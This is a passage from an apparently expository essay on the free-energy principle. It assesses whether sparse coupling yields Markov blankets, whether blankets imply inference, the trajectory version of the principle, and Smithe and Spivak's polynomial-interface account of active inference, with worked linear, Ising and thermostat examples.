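The paper describes the suitable parameters as occupying a "very narrow" space, a conclusion it draws from the algebra without giving a percentage. A linear system with one variable per group and fixed noise has 16 coefficients, and sparse coupling sets four of them to zero. A blanket requires the remaining 12 to satisfy one more equation, so drawing them at random from a continuous distribution would produce an exact blanket with probability zero. Almost no exact equality in nature would pass this test, so failing it is only a limited objection. With couplings of 0.1, the formula above gives a partial correlation of about 0.005, compared with about 0.1 between directly coupled neighbours. A weakly coupled system can therefore be close to having a blanket.

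Aguilera, Poc-López and their co-authors tested two nonlinear systems. The first was a pair of Lorenz systems, sets of three equations known for their chaotic behaviour, coupled through one variable in each. Friston and others had reported a blanket in this system after approximating its density with a Gaussian, though they had not claimed that the exact density had one. Aguilera's team estimated the density directly from ten million trajectories and found that the internal and external variables remained dependent given the two connecting variables. Sparse sampling is probably not the main explanation for this dependence. Although the six-dimensional grid had 25 divisions on each side, and so about 244 million cells, the same procedure gave a dependence near zero when the two systems were uncoupled.

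The second test avoids the sampling problem by using networks small enough for Aguilera and colleagues to calculate the probabilities exactly. Each network was a kinetic Ising model with six units, which are either up or down and tend to respond to one another. They drew 10,000 sets of couplings for each setting. Networks with equal couplings in both directions had exact blankets. In networks with unequal couplings, the dependence between inside and outside grew as the system moved further from equilibrium. They measured distance from equilibrium by how easily an observer could tell a recording of the network from the same recording played backwards. The dependence was largest near the transition between ordered and disordered behaviour. Stronger interactions alone can't explain this, because the equilibrium networks had no such dependence. Both tests involved only six variables, though,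 and Aguilera and colleagues note that larger systems might behave differently.

### Requiring both conditions

Friston and colleagues accept that neither condition implies the other, but they require both. This also excludes the converse example, which they would regard as a fine-tuned blanket without sparse coupling.

To satisfy both conditions, they exclude solenoidal flow between η and s on one side and a and μ on the other. This works for linear systems. Without that flow, μ can enter the drift of η and s only through the precision entries U_ημ and U_sμ, and sparse coupling requires that μ not enter at all. The matrix that multiplies those two entries is always invertible, so both must be zero, and U_ημ = 0 is the blanket condition. The four-variable counterexample has solenoidal flow of strength 3/8 between η and a and between s and μ, so the restriction excludes it.

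The reply is consistent, but although short-range forces may then account for sparse coupling, they don't prevent circulation between a and η. Sparse coupling makes circulation more likely. In a weakly coupled linear system, the circulation between two variables is proportional to the difference between their influences on each other. Under sparse coupling, η can't act directly on a, so the two influences differ whenever a acts directly on η. One should therefore expect circulation when an agent moves things in its surroundings that don't directly move its muscles.

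The restriction also implies more than a blanket. By the same argument, U_sμ and U_ηa are zero, so in the long-run density the groups form a chain, η–s–a–μ, in which each group is independent of the rest given its neighbours. In the count above, a blanket alone left 11 of the 12 coefficients free, whereas the proposed form leaves nine. A system can also have both sparse coupling and a blanket without meeting the restriction. Biehl and colleagues constructed one in which circulation links every pair of variables.

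Parr and colleagues had used a stricter version, which excludes circulation between all four groups. Biehl and colleagues showed what this does to the agent. Without circulation, a direct influence from one group to another must come with an influence in return. Sparse coupling says that η does not act on a, so a cannot act directly on η. For the same reason, since μ does not act on s, s cannot act directly on μ. The equations of motion themselves become a chain:

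f_η(η, s), f_s(η, s, a), f_a(s, a, μ), f_μ(a, μ).

In the vision example, activity on the retina could reach the visual cortex only by way of the eye's movements, and moving the eye could affect the outside world only by way of the retina. It's hard to see why one would call such variables "sensory" and "active". (Biehl and colleagues state this result without ruling out circulation between s and a. It needs that assumption, since one can construct systems with such circulation in which s still drives μ directly. Parr and colleagues do make the assumption, so the objection applies to them.)

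Friston and colleagues regard the chain as a special case that may be common where interactions are short-range. Their example is a bacterium with a sensory surface, active filaments beneath it, and the rest of the cell inside, which is reasonable as a picture of layers. For creatures with brains, they prefer their more general form, which permits circulation between η and s and between a and μ. In that form, a can act directly on η, but the strength of that action is the product of the circulation between η and s and the statistical link between s and a. The agent's ability to act therefore depends on a particular kind of oscillation between the world and its senses.

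### Large systems and weak blankets

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, derive the exact condition under which a missing coupling gives conditional independence. Heins also worked on the study of Lorenz systems and Ising networks. For linear systems with one variable per group, if μ does not act on η, a blanket exists exactly when

R_ηs U_sμ + R_ηa U_aμ + R_ημ U_μμ = 0.

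Each term multiplies the circulation between η and some variable by that variable's statistical link to μ. In the four-variable example, the terms sum to 36/255, the size of the unwanted entry in U, rather than to zero. Heins and Da Costa agree with the critics that, in general, coupling has no straightforward relationship to blankets.

They hope to find blankets in large systems. They point out that one can't call blankets rare without saying which systems one expects to meet. If circulation and statistical links are both local, R and U consist mostly of zeros, and the proportion of zeros rises with the number of variables. Two long lists of mostly zeros will seldom have non-zero entries in the same place, so sums like the one above will usually be zero.

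Two of the premises need support. A zero in U already means that two variables are independent given the rest, so assuming that U is mostly zeros assumes much of the conclusion. And sparse coupling doesn't guarantee that R is sparse. In the system that Biehl and colleagues built to satisfy both conditions, circulation links η and μ even though neither acts on the other.

The conclusion is also weaker than it looks. Take 1,000 separate copies of the four-variable system, and group all the η variables together, all the s variables together, and so on. R and U are almost entirely zeros. A randomly chosen pair of external and internal variables is independent given the boundary with probability 99.9%, because the two almost always come from different copies. But a blanket around the whole group requires all one million pairs to be independent given the boundary, and 1,000 of them are not. The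 total dependence between inside and outside is about 12 nats, 1,000 times that of a single copy. As we add copies, the proportion of dependent pairs falls towards zero while the total dependence grows without limit. A real boundary may behave similarly if the number of dependent pairs grows with its surface area.

Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems*, relaxes the requirement with a weak blanket, which permits "controlled, but not strictly sparse" coupling between a system and its environment. Sakthivadivel argues that such coupling is ubiquitous in systems with many variables, and presents this as a proof of Friston's conjecture that sparse coupling leads to blankets. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, explains the result using a "blanket index", which is zero for a strict Markov blanket, rises as the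 coupling becomes denser, and tends to zero as systems get larger. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel, Millidge and others, 2022) concedes that blankets are rare in small systems but holds that they are ubiquitous in large ones, and that most physical systems are large.

This accommodates the small counterexamples, and using approximate blankets seems sensible, since no experiment could verify an exact one. But a small index supports the rest of the derivation only if it measures the quantity the derivation needs, and the thousand copies show that the proportion of dependent pairs is not that quantity. The claim about large systems also leaves open which variables make up the blanket. Ramstead describes the probability of finding a blanket between subsets of a system as approaching 1, and the thousand copies contain many such blankets, since the inside of one copy is independent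 of the outside of another. But their existence doesn't show whether a particular cell's membrane is a blanket. In Pearson's simulated dish, for example, a spot was screened off by a thick band of the surrounding field, not by its own edge.

Raja and colleagues had argued that the free-energy principle can't describe some interesting systems because they have no blankets. In his reply, Ramstead accepts that this follows from their premises but denies that any large enough system lacks a blanket. He suggests that even a candle flame, Friston's 2013 example of something without a blanket, may have a weak one. If nearly every large system has a weak blanket, having one can no longer distinguish a cell from a flame.

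## Does a Markov blanket make internal states infer external ones?

Even in the rare system that satisfies both the sparse-coupling condition and the stationary-independence condition exactly, Friston's conclusion needs a further step. A blanket is a fact about which variables are independent of which, whereas inference requires something inside the system to correspond to a belief about the outside that is at least roughly right. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai granted both conditions, examined this step in the 2013 argument, and concluded that it fails.

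### A belief that depends only on the internal state

The free energy lemma of 2013 needs a belief density q(η | μ) whose divergence from the posterior has no slope in the μ and a directions. Friston's proof discusses what would follow if such a density existed, but doesn't show that one does. Biehl and colleagues found a system that has none:

η̇ = −η + ½a + noise,

where s, a and μ each decay to zero at rate 1, with independent noise of their own. The active state pushes the external state, and no other variables interact. Since μ is independent of everything else, the system satisfies both blanket conditions. Given a, the external state follows a bell curve with mean a/4.

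The actual drift of the active state is −a. Now take a belief with the correct variance, 17/16, and a mean m that may depend on μ. The part of the free energy that involves a is

a²/2 + (8/17)(m − a/4)²,

and descending it would give a drift of −(18a − 4m)/17. This equals −a only if m = a/4. But m can depend only on μ, which carries no information about a, so no choice of m works for every value of a. Changing the shape of the belief doesn't help, because only its mean affects this slope. Biehl and colleagues also gave counterexamples for more general equations of motion, so the lemma can't be saved by restoring the circulation terms that Friston had dropped.

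Friston, Da Costa and Parr later adopted a restriction on circulation that would exclude this system, because the influence between a and η runs only from a to η. In a linear system that obeys the restriction, the posterior depends on s alone and suitable belief densities exist, but they can be very bad beliefs.

Biehl and colleagues show this with a chain, η–s–a–μ, in which neighbours influence each other with strength ½. The posterior for η is a bell curve with mean s/2 and variance 1. As the belief, they choose a bell curve with the same variance and a fixed mean m, whatever the internal state. Its divergence from the posterior is

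½(m − s/2)².

This contains neither a nor μ, so both slopes are zero and the lemma holds for any value of m. When s is 0, the posterior is centred on 0, so a belief centred on 10 has a divergence of 50 nats from it. Descending that belief's free energy still reproduces the motion of a and μ exactly. A larger m or a more extreme s can make the divergence arbitrarily large.

Friston took the zero slopes as a sign that the belief equalled the posterior. A zero slope at one point can indicate a minimum. But if the slopes in μ and a are zero everywhere, the divergence does not change with either, so it is no lower at one internal state than at another. Even at a minimum, the divergence need not be zero, because the best belief in a limited family may still be a poor approximation to the posterior.

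For linear systems with one variable per group, let h(s, a) be the posterior mean. The divergence contains a multiple of (m(μ) − h(s, a))², whose slope in μ is proportional to (m(μ) − h(s, a)) dm/dμ. No other term in the slope contains s or a, so if h varies at all, the total can be zero everywhere only if dm/dμ is zero. Under the 2013 equations of motion, then, whenever the blanket carries any information about η, the lemma holds only for beliefs whose mean does not depend on the internal state. This is nearly the opposite of Friston's aim, which was for internal states to encode where things are outside.

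Letting q depend on s and a as well as μ makes the lemma true, because one can then set q equal to the posterior. Biehl and colleagues accept this but call the resulting lemma trivial. With an exact blanket, the posterior given s and a doesn't involve μ, so the internal state has no role in such a belief. They allow that Friston may have meant something like this, because statisticians often leave the observed data out of the notation for q. Leaving the data out is harmless when they stay fixed while someone improves the belief, but in Friston's system the data (s and a) change continually, and a changes partly because of μ.

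### Does the blanket hold the belief?

The later version, which attaches beliefs to μ̂(b) rather than to μ, avoids these counterexamples but faces the other objection from Biehl and colleagues, that the blanket may be what encodes the belief. They support this objection with the data-processing inequality. The actual internal state μ is related to μ̂ only through the blanket, so the inequality implies that μ can't carry more information about the belief than the blanket does.

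In the three-variable Gaussian example from Da Costa and colleagues, where μ̂(b) = −b/2, the blanket state b determines μ̂ exactly, but the actual internal state accounts for only a third of the variance of μ̂. The blanket state also accounts for a third of the variance of the external state η, while the internal state accounts for only a ninth, so an observer would learn more about the external state by measuring the blanket state than by measuring the internal state.

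To some extent this is true of any perceiver. A brain can't learn more about a scene than the light reaching the eyes conveys. But that limit applies to everything the eyes have ever received, whereas stationary independence concerns the boundary at a single moment. A driver who checked the mirror two seconds ago knows there is a lorry behind, though nothing now on the retina shows it. If the driver's present sensory and active states were an exact Markov blanket, this would be impossible, because the internal states could contain no information about the lorry beyond what those states contain. The condition the later version relies on therefore excludes a common use of memory.

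Friston and colleagues' comparison with averaged brain recordings doesn't remove the problem. Averaging is a sound way for an experimenter to discover what a brain region responds to, but the brain itself doesn't have the average. The animal's next action depends on its actual internal state, which in the Gaussian example is often far from μ̂.

Friston and colleagues also argue that the size of the divergence doesn't matter. Adding a constant to the free energy leaves its slopes unchanged, so a system that descends the surprise also descends the free energy of a belief that is wrong by a constant amount. This is correct as a claim about motion, but it doesn't show that the belief is any good, as the belief centred on 10 makes clear. When a statistician lowers free energy by adjusting q, the surprise is fixed, so every reduction brings q closer to the posterior. If the divergence is constant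 instead, a reduction means only that the system has moved to a more probable state. I think the main weakness of the reply is that the equation still holds but the reason for calling it inference no longer applies.

### The average flow and the moving average

Even if one accepts beliefs about averages, the later version still needs an account of how the averages move. Parr and colleagues used the drift formula to get the motion of η̂(b), the most likely external state. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and others object that this confuses two quantities.

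A barometer illustrates the difference. Each reading corresponds to a typical amount of rain. The average flow given a reading is how fast the rain is getting heavier, averaged over all the occasions when the needle shows that reading. The other quantity is how fast the typical amount for the current reading changes as the needle moves. If the needle stays still, that amount doesn't change, even if the rain is getting heavier.

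Aguilera and colleagues work through a case with two variables:

η̇ = −η + 1.2b + noise

ḃ = −η − b + noise.

With their noise strength, the most likely external state is η̂(b) = b/21. When b is 1, η rises at an average rate of 1.2 − 1/21, or about 1.15, while b falls at an average rate of about 1.05. Since η̂ is b/21, it falls at an average rate of about 0.05. The average flow of η is therefore 23 times as large as the rate of change of η̂, and in the opposite direction. It would wrongly predict that η̂ moves away from zero, whereas the system spirals in towards zero.

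This example is slightly unfair to Parr and colleagues, because η and b circulate in it, which their derivation excludes. But the problem remains without circulation. Aguilera and colleagues find that, to first order in weak couplings, the average flow is then zero while η̂ still moves. In the Gaussian case the average flow is exactly zero, because η̂(b) is the peak of the density for that b, where the slope is zero. The equation for the internal side, in which μ̂ descends the slope of F, has the same problem.

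In the three-variable example, F has its minimum at μ̂ for every b, so this slope is always zero and the equation, taken literally, implies that μ̂ never moves. But μ̂ rises from −1 to 0 when b falls from 2 to 0.

In a simulation with six variables and couplings of 0.1, Aguilera and colleagues compared η̂ with a variable driven by the average flow. Errors from noise accumulated in that variable, so it followed a random walk, while η̂ did not. The two also diverged in a second simulation with very little noise, in which the agent observed its environment without affecting it. Aguilera and colleagues show that, for weak couplings, the two agree only if there is no noise at all and the agent does not affect its environment.

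One could claim only that the average flow points down the free-energy gradient. Aguilera and colleagues raise two objections to this weaker claim. First, the synchronisation map relates the motion of η̂ to that of μ̂, so it no longer links the flows. The theory therefore needs a new map, which they construct for linear systems. Second, and more seriously, no variable in the system moves according to the average flow. They compare the weaker claim to saying that a population's behaviour maximises fitness on average, from which one can infer little about what any particular animal will do.

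### What the defenders conceded

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel agree that the average flow and the flow of the average differ. They blame the notation used by Parr and colleagues, who put the dot for a rate of change over the symbol for the most likely state when they should have written the average of a rate of change. On this reading, the free-energy principle never assumed that the two were equal.

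The correction is reasonable, but it invalidates the chain-rule step from external to internal motion. That step requires the actual motion of η̂, whereas the corrected equation describes an average flow.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel also say that the critics expect too much of free-energy gradients. Surprise and free energy may share a minimum without producing the same motion. They give the example of two flows on a plane, one moving every point straight to the origin and the other moving every point in a circle around it. A quarter turn of the arrows converts one flow into the other, and both are at rest only at the origin. They add that the principle leaves open whether systems really minimise free energy or can merely be described that way.

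Da Costa and colleagues' Gaussian result about where the average internal state lies is roughly all that still holds. The stronger claim, that internal states move towards better beliefs by descending free energy, does not follow.

Sakthivadivel separately goes further and calls the version about states "inappropriate for certain simple systems". He argues that a linear system settles towards a fixed average and so matches a minimum of free energy, but doesn't track a minimum that moves. On his account, the principle explains little about linear systems because they do little of interest. This may be true, but linear systems are also where one can check the theory exactly. Aguilera and colleagues had already pointed out that the theory was designed for Gaussian systems, most of which are linear, and they doubted that stronger or nonlinear couplings would make its assumptions easier to satisfy.

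### From states to trajectories

Sakthivadivel proposed replacing probabilities of states with probabilities of whole paths, drawing on the physicist E. T. Jaynes's principle of maximum calibre. One chooses the probability distribution over paths that has the greatest entropy among those that agree with what one knows, such as the average path. Sakthivadivel conjectured that a system described this way could be read as updating a belief at each moment, but didn't prove it.

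Friston and co-workers developed a trajectory version in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022). *On Bayesian Mechanics* calls this the simplest and most general form of the principle, and traces it to Friston's early work on signal processing. The theory uses generalised coordinates, which add velocity, acceleration and further derivatives to the position at a given moment. Like the terms of a Taylor series, these coordinates describe a short stretch of path.

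Each path has an action, a number that is larger for less probable paths. For ordinary white noise, the action mainly adds up how hard the noise would have to push to make the system depart from its drift. For a linear system with a given starting point, the path of least action follows the drift with no push from the noise. Under sparse coupling, the drift of μ depends only on s, a and μ, so the history of the blanket determines the most likely internal path without any need to know η. That history also determines a posterior distribution over external paths. The theory pairs the most likely internal path with this posterior and treats the path as encoding a belief. The free energy is again surprise plus divergence, now for paths, and the most likely internal and active paths minimise it.

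This version doesn't assume a steady state, and it allows the driver to remember the lorry. It also avoids the confusion about average flows, since it no longer averages over every history that passes through the same blanket state. And it fits better with sparse coupling, which separates histories rather than present states when the noise sources are independent.

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* also assumes that sparse coupling divides the system into η, s, a and μ, and that the noise is Gaussian and smooth, with the same strength in every state. Its description by derivatives is exact only when the drift is linear. When Biehl and colleagues criticised an earlier version in generalised coordinates, they warned that white noise has no well-defined derivatives and that different ways of smoothing it can give very different statistics. They extended their counterexamples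 to that version by treating each order of derivative as an independent copy of the original system. These counterexamples don't transfer directly to the newer version, which attaches beliefs to most likely paths.

The result also describes the most likely path, the path of least action, which may not be the actual one. Only "conservative" particles, whose internal and active states have no noise of their own, are certain to follow it. The chemistry inside a cell is noisy, so a cell's actual path will almost always differ from the most likely one.

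Even without internal noise, it's unclear how much inference the result establishes. Consider a system with no active state:

η̇ = −η + noise

ṡ = 5η − s + noise

μ̇ = −kμ + s.

The internal state μ keeps a fading record of s, and k sets how quickly the record fades. With noise of unit strength (Γ = 1), η has a variance of 1. An estimate of η from the present s alone can reach an error variance of 0.54. Adding the present μ reduces this to 0.41 if k = 1, and to 0.33 if k = √26 (about 5.1). No estimate from the full history of s can do better than 0.33. There is therefore a good case that a system with k near 5.1 infers η, because its present state retains everything useful from the past, and a weaker case for a system with k = 1.

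The trajectory result doesn't distinguish between them. For any k, the internal state follows its path of least action, because it has no noise. For any k, one can also recover s from the whole internal path, since s = μ̇ + kμ, and then calculate the posterior for η. The internal path encodes the right belief in the sense that it contains the information needed to calculate that belief. The inference is in the map from paths to beliefs, which the theorist supplies.

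Researchers have recently assessed the trajectory version differently, partly because they want different things from it. Beck and Ramstead, in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), say that the move to paths resolved several technical objections, and they attribute many of the criticisms to the earlier focus on static blankets. They are right about the steady state, but a moving blanket would not change the difference between k = 1 and k = 5.1. De Vries recommends Beck and Ramstead's derivation from maximum calibre to engineers as a more direct route to active inference than Friston's physics. Engineers can choose k themselves, so it matters less to them that the theorem does not fix its value.

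Kearney (2026), in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, uses a mathematical duality between active inference and maximum calibre to connect them to a theory of consciousness. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* (2025) still made the strong claim that the free-energy principle explains why anything that physically exists "looks as if it infers" the properties of its environment.

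*A Matter of Time* (2026), which proposes a general theory of agency, keeps the mathematics but rejects that claim. It treats Markov blankets and active inference as "derived redescriptions" of systems that are agents because their organisation maintains itself and measures and controls what happens to it. On this view, describing a system in terms of inference is useful only after one has established that it is an agent.

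## How do compositional approaches stipulate an interface?

After declaring an agent's inputs and outputs, the modeller chooses a system to receive the inputs and produce the outputs. The system need not be probabilistic, and the description includes no beliefs until the modeller adds a statistical model.

### Machines and wiring

The simplest interface is a pair of sets (O, I), where O contains the possible outputs and I the possible inputs. For a heated room, O might be the whole-number temperatures on a thermometer, and I might be {on, off}, for the heater. This pair leaves open how the room behaves. In *Structured Active Inference*, Smithe fills it in with a Moore machine, a standard device from computer science. A Moore machine on (O, I) has a set of states S and two functions:

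readout: S → O

update: S × I → S.

The room's state is its temperature t, and the readout shows t. The update adds one degree if the heater is on and subtracts one if it is off. A thermostat can be a second Moore machine, whose input is the desired temperature minus the actual one and whose output is "on" or "off". Its state is its current output. The update sets the state to "on" if the input is positive and "off" otherwise.

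To connect the two machines, first place them side by side. The combined interface has a pair of outputs, the temperature t and the heater signal h, and a pair of inputs, one for each machine. Then choose an outer interface for the whole assembly. Here its output is the temperature and its input is a dial setting d. A lens is a rule for fitting the inner interface into the outer one, and it consists of two functions that run in opposite directions:

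outward: (t, h) ↦ t

inward: (t, h, d) ↦ (h, d − t).

The outward function displays the temperature and hides the heater signal. The inward function determines each machine's input. The room gets h from the thermostat, and the thermostat gets the gap d − t. With the dial at 20, a room that starts at 18 degrees with the heater off behaves as follows.

| Step | Temperature | Heater signal | Room receives | Thermostat receives |
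|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | off | off | 2 |
| 1 | 17 | on | on | 3 |
| 2 | 18 | on | on | 2 |
| 3 | 19 | on | on | 1 |
| 4 | 20 | on | on | 0 |
| 5 | 21 | off | off | −1 |

After this the temperature cycles between 21 and 18, because the thermostat always responds one step late.

The assembly is again a Moore machine, with state (t, h), output t and input d, so one can wire it into a house in the same way. A Moore machine is also a lens from the interface (S, S) to (O, I), with the readout as its outward function and the update as its inward one. Wiring is therefore composition of lenses, and the grouping doesn't matter. For example, wiring rooms into floors and floors into a house gives the same machine as wiring all the rooms together at once.

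David Spivak, a mathematician whose work on interfaces Smithe builds on, described the same idea in a talk to the Active Inference Institute. *Dynamic Interfaces and Arrangements* (Spivak, 2022) gives the example of a computer. Two transistors make a NAND gate, three NAND gates make an OR gate, and enough nesting produces the whole machine.

Smithe points out that a system on a combined interface can't always be split into systems on the component interfaces. Two clock faces driven by a single mechanism have the same combined interface as two separate clocks, but they can't be divided into two independent machines, so the interface doesn't determine how many separate systems are behind it.

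### Inputs that depend on the output

A pair (O, I) has the same inputs whatever the system is doing, so it can't describe a person who closes their eyes. A polynomial interface gives each output its own set of inputs. Suppose open eyes can receive any of four images, while closed eyes receive only a single blank signal. The interface is

y⁴ + y.

Each term stands for one configuration, and its exponent counts the inputs available in it (y is short for y¹). The letter y is only a placeholder. Terms with the same exponent are combined, so a coefficient counts the configurations that have that number of inputs. In Spivak's example, y⁵ + 62y³ + 2y⁰, one configuration has five possible inputs, 62 have three, and two have none.

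The general form is

p = Σ y^p[i],

where the sum runs over the configurations i, and p[i] is the set of inputs available in configuration i. Setting y to 1 turns every term into 1 and so counts the configurations, which is why p(1) denotes the set of them. The earlier pair (O, I) becomes Oy^I, in which every exponent is the same.

A simple machine on y⁴ + y has two states, eyes open and eyes closed. If the eyes are open, images 1, 2 and 3 leave them open, and image 4, a glare, closes them. If they are closed, the blank signal opens them. These five rules are enough, whereas a machine with a fixed set of five inputs would need ten, half of them for impossible events such as an image arriving at closed eyes.

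Spivak uses polynomials because ordinary algebraic operations correspond to ways of combining interfaces. Adding two polynomials gives a system that can switch between one interface and the other. Multiplying 5y⁴ by 6y³ gives 30y⁷, a system that shows one configuration from each interface but receives an input through only one of them at a time (4 + 3 possibilities). Placing the same two side by side gives 30y¹², because both receive inputs at once (4 × 3 possibilities).

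Such a machine needs something to supply its inputs before it can run. A fixed environment for the eyes presents the same one of the four images whenever they are open and the blank signal whenever they are closed. The eyes open and close for ever if that image is number 4, but stay open if it is number 1. Smithe (2021), in *Some Notions of (Open) Dynamical System on Polynomial Interfaces*, uses fixed environments to define open systems in continuous as well as discrete time. The definition requires that fixing an input for every configuration produce an ordinary closed system, in which running for two seconds and then for three has the same effect as running for five.

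An environment that changes is also a machine, and the eyes' interface determines the environment's interface, which here is 4y². The environment has four outputs, one for each image it could present, and two inputs, one for open eyes and one for closed eyes.

The wiring can also change. In Spivak's example of a video call, muting someone changes whose outputs reach whose inputs. For any two interfaces p and q, there is an interface [p, q] whose outputs are ways of wiring p into q. A machine on [p, q] can rewire the system as it runs. For the person getting on a bicycle, Smithe sketches an agent whose actions change its interface and make matching changes to the model behind it.

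### From a statistical model to a system that solves it

Smithe adds inference to the machines described so far, starting from a generative model. Suppose someone believes that a room's temperature follows a bell curve with mean 20 and variance 1, and that a thermometer adds noise with variance 1. If the thermometer reads 24, the exact Bayesian answer is a bell curve with mean 22 and variance ½.

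The model has a forward part, which predicts readings from temperatures. Smithe pairs it with a backward part, which takes a reading and returns a belief about the temperature. The pair is a kind of lens whose backward part also depends on the prior belief. The modeller then adds a loss, such as free energy, to score the backward part. Smithe calls the lens and loss together a statistical game.

An inference doctrine turns the game into a dynamical system that plays it. The main example in *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* is the Laplace doctrine, which assumes that beliefs are bell curves. For the thermometer, the system's state is an estimate x, the mean of its current belief, and each step moves x down the slope of the free energy:

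x ← x + λ[(reading − x)/(noise variance) − (x − prior mean)/(prior variance)].

The two terms in brackets are errors. One pulls the estimate towards the reading, the other towards the prior. With a step size λ of ¼, an estimate that starts at 20 moves to 21, 21.5, then 21.75, and approaches 22. With λ = 1, it jumps between 20 and 24 forever. The doctrine's definition allows any real number for λ, so applying the doctrine doesn't guarantee that the system reaches the answer.

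The doctrine does guarantee that solutions fit together. Suppose the model has another layer, in which the season influences the temperature and the temperature influences the reading. The doctrine gives one system for each link, and composing the two gives the system for the whole model. This saves work because, according to Smithe's thesis, researchers typically derived the equations for each hierarchical model from scratch. It also suits predictive coding, a popular theory of the brain in which predictions travel towards the senses and errors travel back.

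If the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the losses of the two links, suitably averaged, add up to the loss of the whole model. Free energies don't add up this way because their sum also includes the surprise of the intermediate layer, so the thesis proves a weaker kind of compositionality for them.

A second doctrine, called Hebb–Laplace, also learns the weights that the model uses to make predictions. It changes them according to the product of an error and a level of activity, as in some theories of how connections between neurons strengthen. Smithe points out that this is biologically unrealistic because the weights change on the same timescale as the activity, whereas real synapses change more slowly.

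Both doctrines go from a statistical model to a dynamical system. The free-energy principle goes the other way, from a dynamical system to a model that the system can be said to use. In *Compositional Active Inference II*, Smithe states this difference and leaves the reverse direction, which may be a suitable counterpart of the doctrines, to future work.

The two directions are not equally easy. With λ = ¼, the thermometer's update simplifies to

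x ← ½x + ¼(reading) + 5.

Suppose both variances are 2 instead of 1, and λ is ½. The update is the same, but the correct belief now has a variance of 1 rather than ½. Someone who recorded only x could not tell which model was in use, or therefore how confident the system was supposed to be. The system's builder knows because they started from the model, but anyone starting from the system needs another way to choose one. Friston's derivation uses the long-run density p\* for this.

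### Adding action

The thermometer system revises its estimate but never turns on a heater. Everything the thesis's doctrines produce likewise revises estimates without acting, and Smithe calls the doctrines "inherently perceptual". He lists a full compositional account of active inference among the thesis's future directions.

In *Polynomial Life*, Smithe had already sketched one way to add action. The generative model predicts the system's own configurations as well as the signals it will receive, and the system acts by sampling a configuration from those predictions. Smithe uses this to model homeostasis, the regulation of a quantity such as temperature or blood acidity. The modeller gives the system a very narrow prior centred on the acceptable range. In the thermometer example, a prior variance of 1/100 would keep the estimate at about 20.04 even when the reading was 24. Most of the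 error would remain until the system changed the reading, for example by moving somewhere cooler. Smithe warns against making the prior infinitely narrow, since the system would then ignore the actual temperature.

*Polynomial Life* also asserts that the Laplace doctrine extends from perception to action, but it describes itself as work in progress and defers the proofs of its main results. Using a narrow prior as a goal is not specific to polynomials, because active inference models commonly encode an agent's plans in its prior. The thesis itself raises doubts about putting so much information in a single prior, along with the question of what mathematical form a plan should take.

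In *Structured Active Inference*, Smithe instead defines an agent as a generative model on an interface together with a controller for that model. The model's outputs are observations and its inputs are actions. The controller is a Moore machine whose state is a belief about the model's state. Its readout gives an action for each observation, and its update revises the belief. The environment that produces the observations is separate from the model and may differ greatly from it.

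This reverses the roles of an interface's two halves in *Polynomial Life*, where a configuration was what the agent did and an input was what it sensed. In the 2024 definition, the available actions depend on what the model shows. This fits a cyclist, who can pedal only when on the bicycle. It fits Smithe's example of closed eyes, from the same paper, less well, because what an agent sees depends on whether it closes its eyes.

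The definition also requires less than its terms suggest. It specifies what kinds of function the controller must contain, but not that they work well, so a controller that always chose the same action and never revised its belief would satisfy the formal conditions. Smithe explains that in active inference the controller chooses actions by minimising expected free energy, a forecast of how well each option will turn out, but the definition does not require this.

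The paper is an extended abstract of about two pages, with appendices that sketch the constructions. Smithe promises a full paper. The sketches include agents that manage other agents and a way to rule out sequences of actions that don't fit together, which Smithe hopes will help verify the safety of artificial agents. The definitions are explicit enough to use, but the paper reports no implementation or experiment.

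### Is an interface a Markov blanket?

Smithe has described the relation between polynomials and Markov blankets in several ways. The boldest claim is in the August 2021 draft, *Some Notions of (Open) Dynamical System on Polynomial Interfaces*, where Smithe calls the blanket an informal notion and expresses the belief that polynomials are "sufficient to formalize this concept precisely". Smithe is more careful in *Polynomial Life*, hoping that polynomials will help make thinking about blankets precise where it departs from the term's established use in Bayesian networks.

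Later works varied in how cautiously they compared the interface to a blanket. In *Compositional Active Inference II*, Smithe gives a polynomial a role "akin to" that of a blanket. According to the thesis, *Polynomial Life* suggested that polynomials formalise the blanket. By 2024 Smithe was calling the interface a "compositional abstraction" of the blanket and a vast generalisation of it. In the 2022 talk, Spivak put the comparison on a slide as a question, "Markov blankets?"

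It seems right to question whether an interface is a Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is defined as a conditional independence in a probability distribution, whereas an interface has no probabilities in it. Systems with the same interface can therefore differ in whether they have a blanket.

Two systems can have identical interfaces and wiring even though the interface is a Markov blanket in only one of them. For example, a sender tosses a fair coin at each step and displays the result as a 0 or a 1, and a receiver stores the digit displayed one step earlier. If the sender also keeps a hidden copy of its previous digit, that copy always equals the receiver's stored digit. Their mutual information given the current display is then 0.69 nats, the maximum for two binary digits, so the display is not a Markov blanket between them. If the hidden digit instead comes from a separate coin toss, it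 is independent of the stored digit given the current display, so the display is a Markov blanket.

The wiring does guarantee that the sender's hidden digit can affect the receiver only through the display. This restricts direct influence, and is much closer to the sparse-coupling condition than to stationary independence. Smithe's statements about blankets are remarks rather than theorems, and the coin example rules out any general theorem deriving independence at a single moment from the interface alone.

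A more sympathetic reading of the 2024 claim takes "blanket" to mean one fixed set of actions and one fixed set of observations, as people who build active-inference agents often do. A polynomial interface does generalise that arrangement. Smithe introduces the new framework as a replacement for models with such an "unchanging" blanket, and checks that it recovers the familiar models, with a small technical adjustment, when the sets are fixed. But the interface doesn't generalise the conditional independence that Friston's derivation needs.

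### What the modeller has to supply

At the end of the talk, Spivak listed the work needed to bring active inference into the polynomial framework. Someone would have to specify all the interfaces that house free-energy minimisers, work out how the minimisers arrange themselves, and explain how an arrangement of them forms a larger minimiser. Spivak admitted having no specifics and offered an "accounting system" instead.

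Even a single agent requires a fairly long list of choices. The table shows them for the thermometer system, with a heater added so that the system can act.

| What the modeller supplies | In the example |
|---|---|
| Interface | Readings come in; the heater setting goes out |
| Time | Separate steps |
| Generative model | Temperature has mean 20 and variance 1; the thermometer adds noise with variance 1 |
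| Family of beliefs | Bell curves |
| Loss | Free energy |
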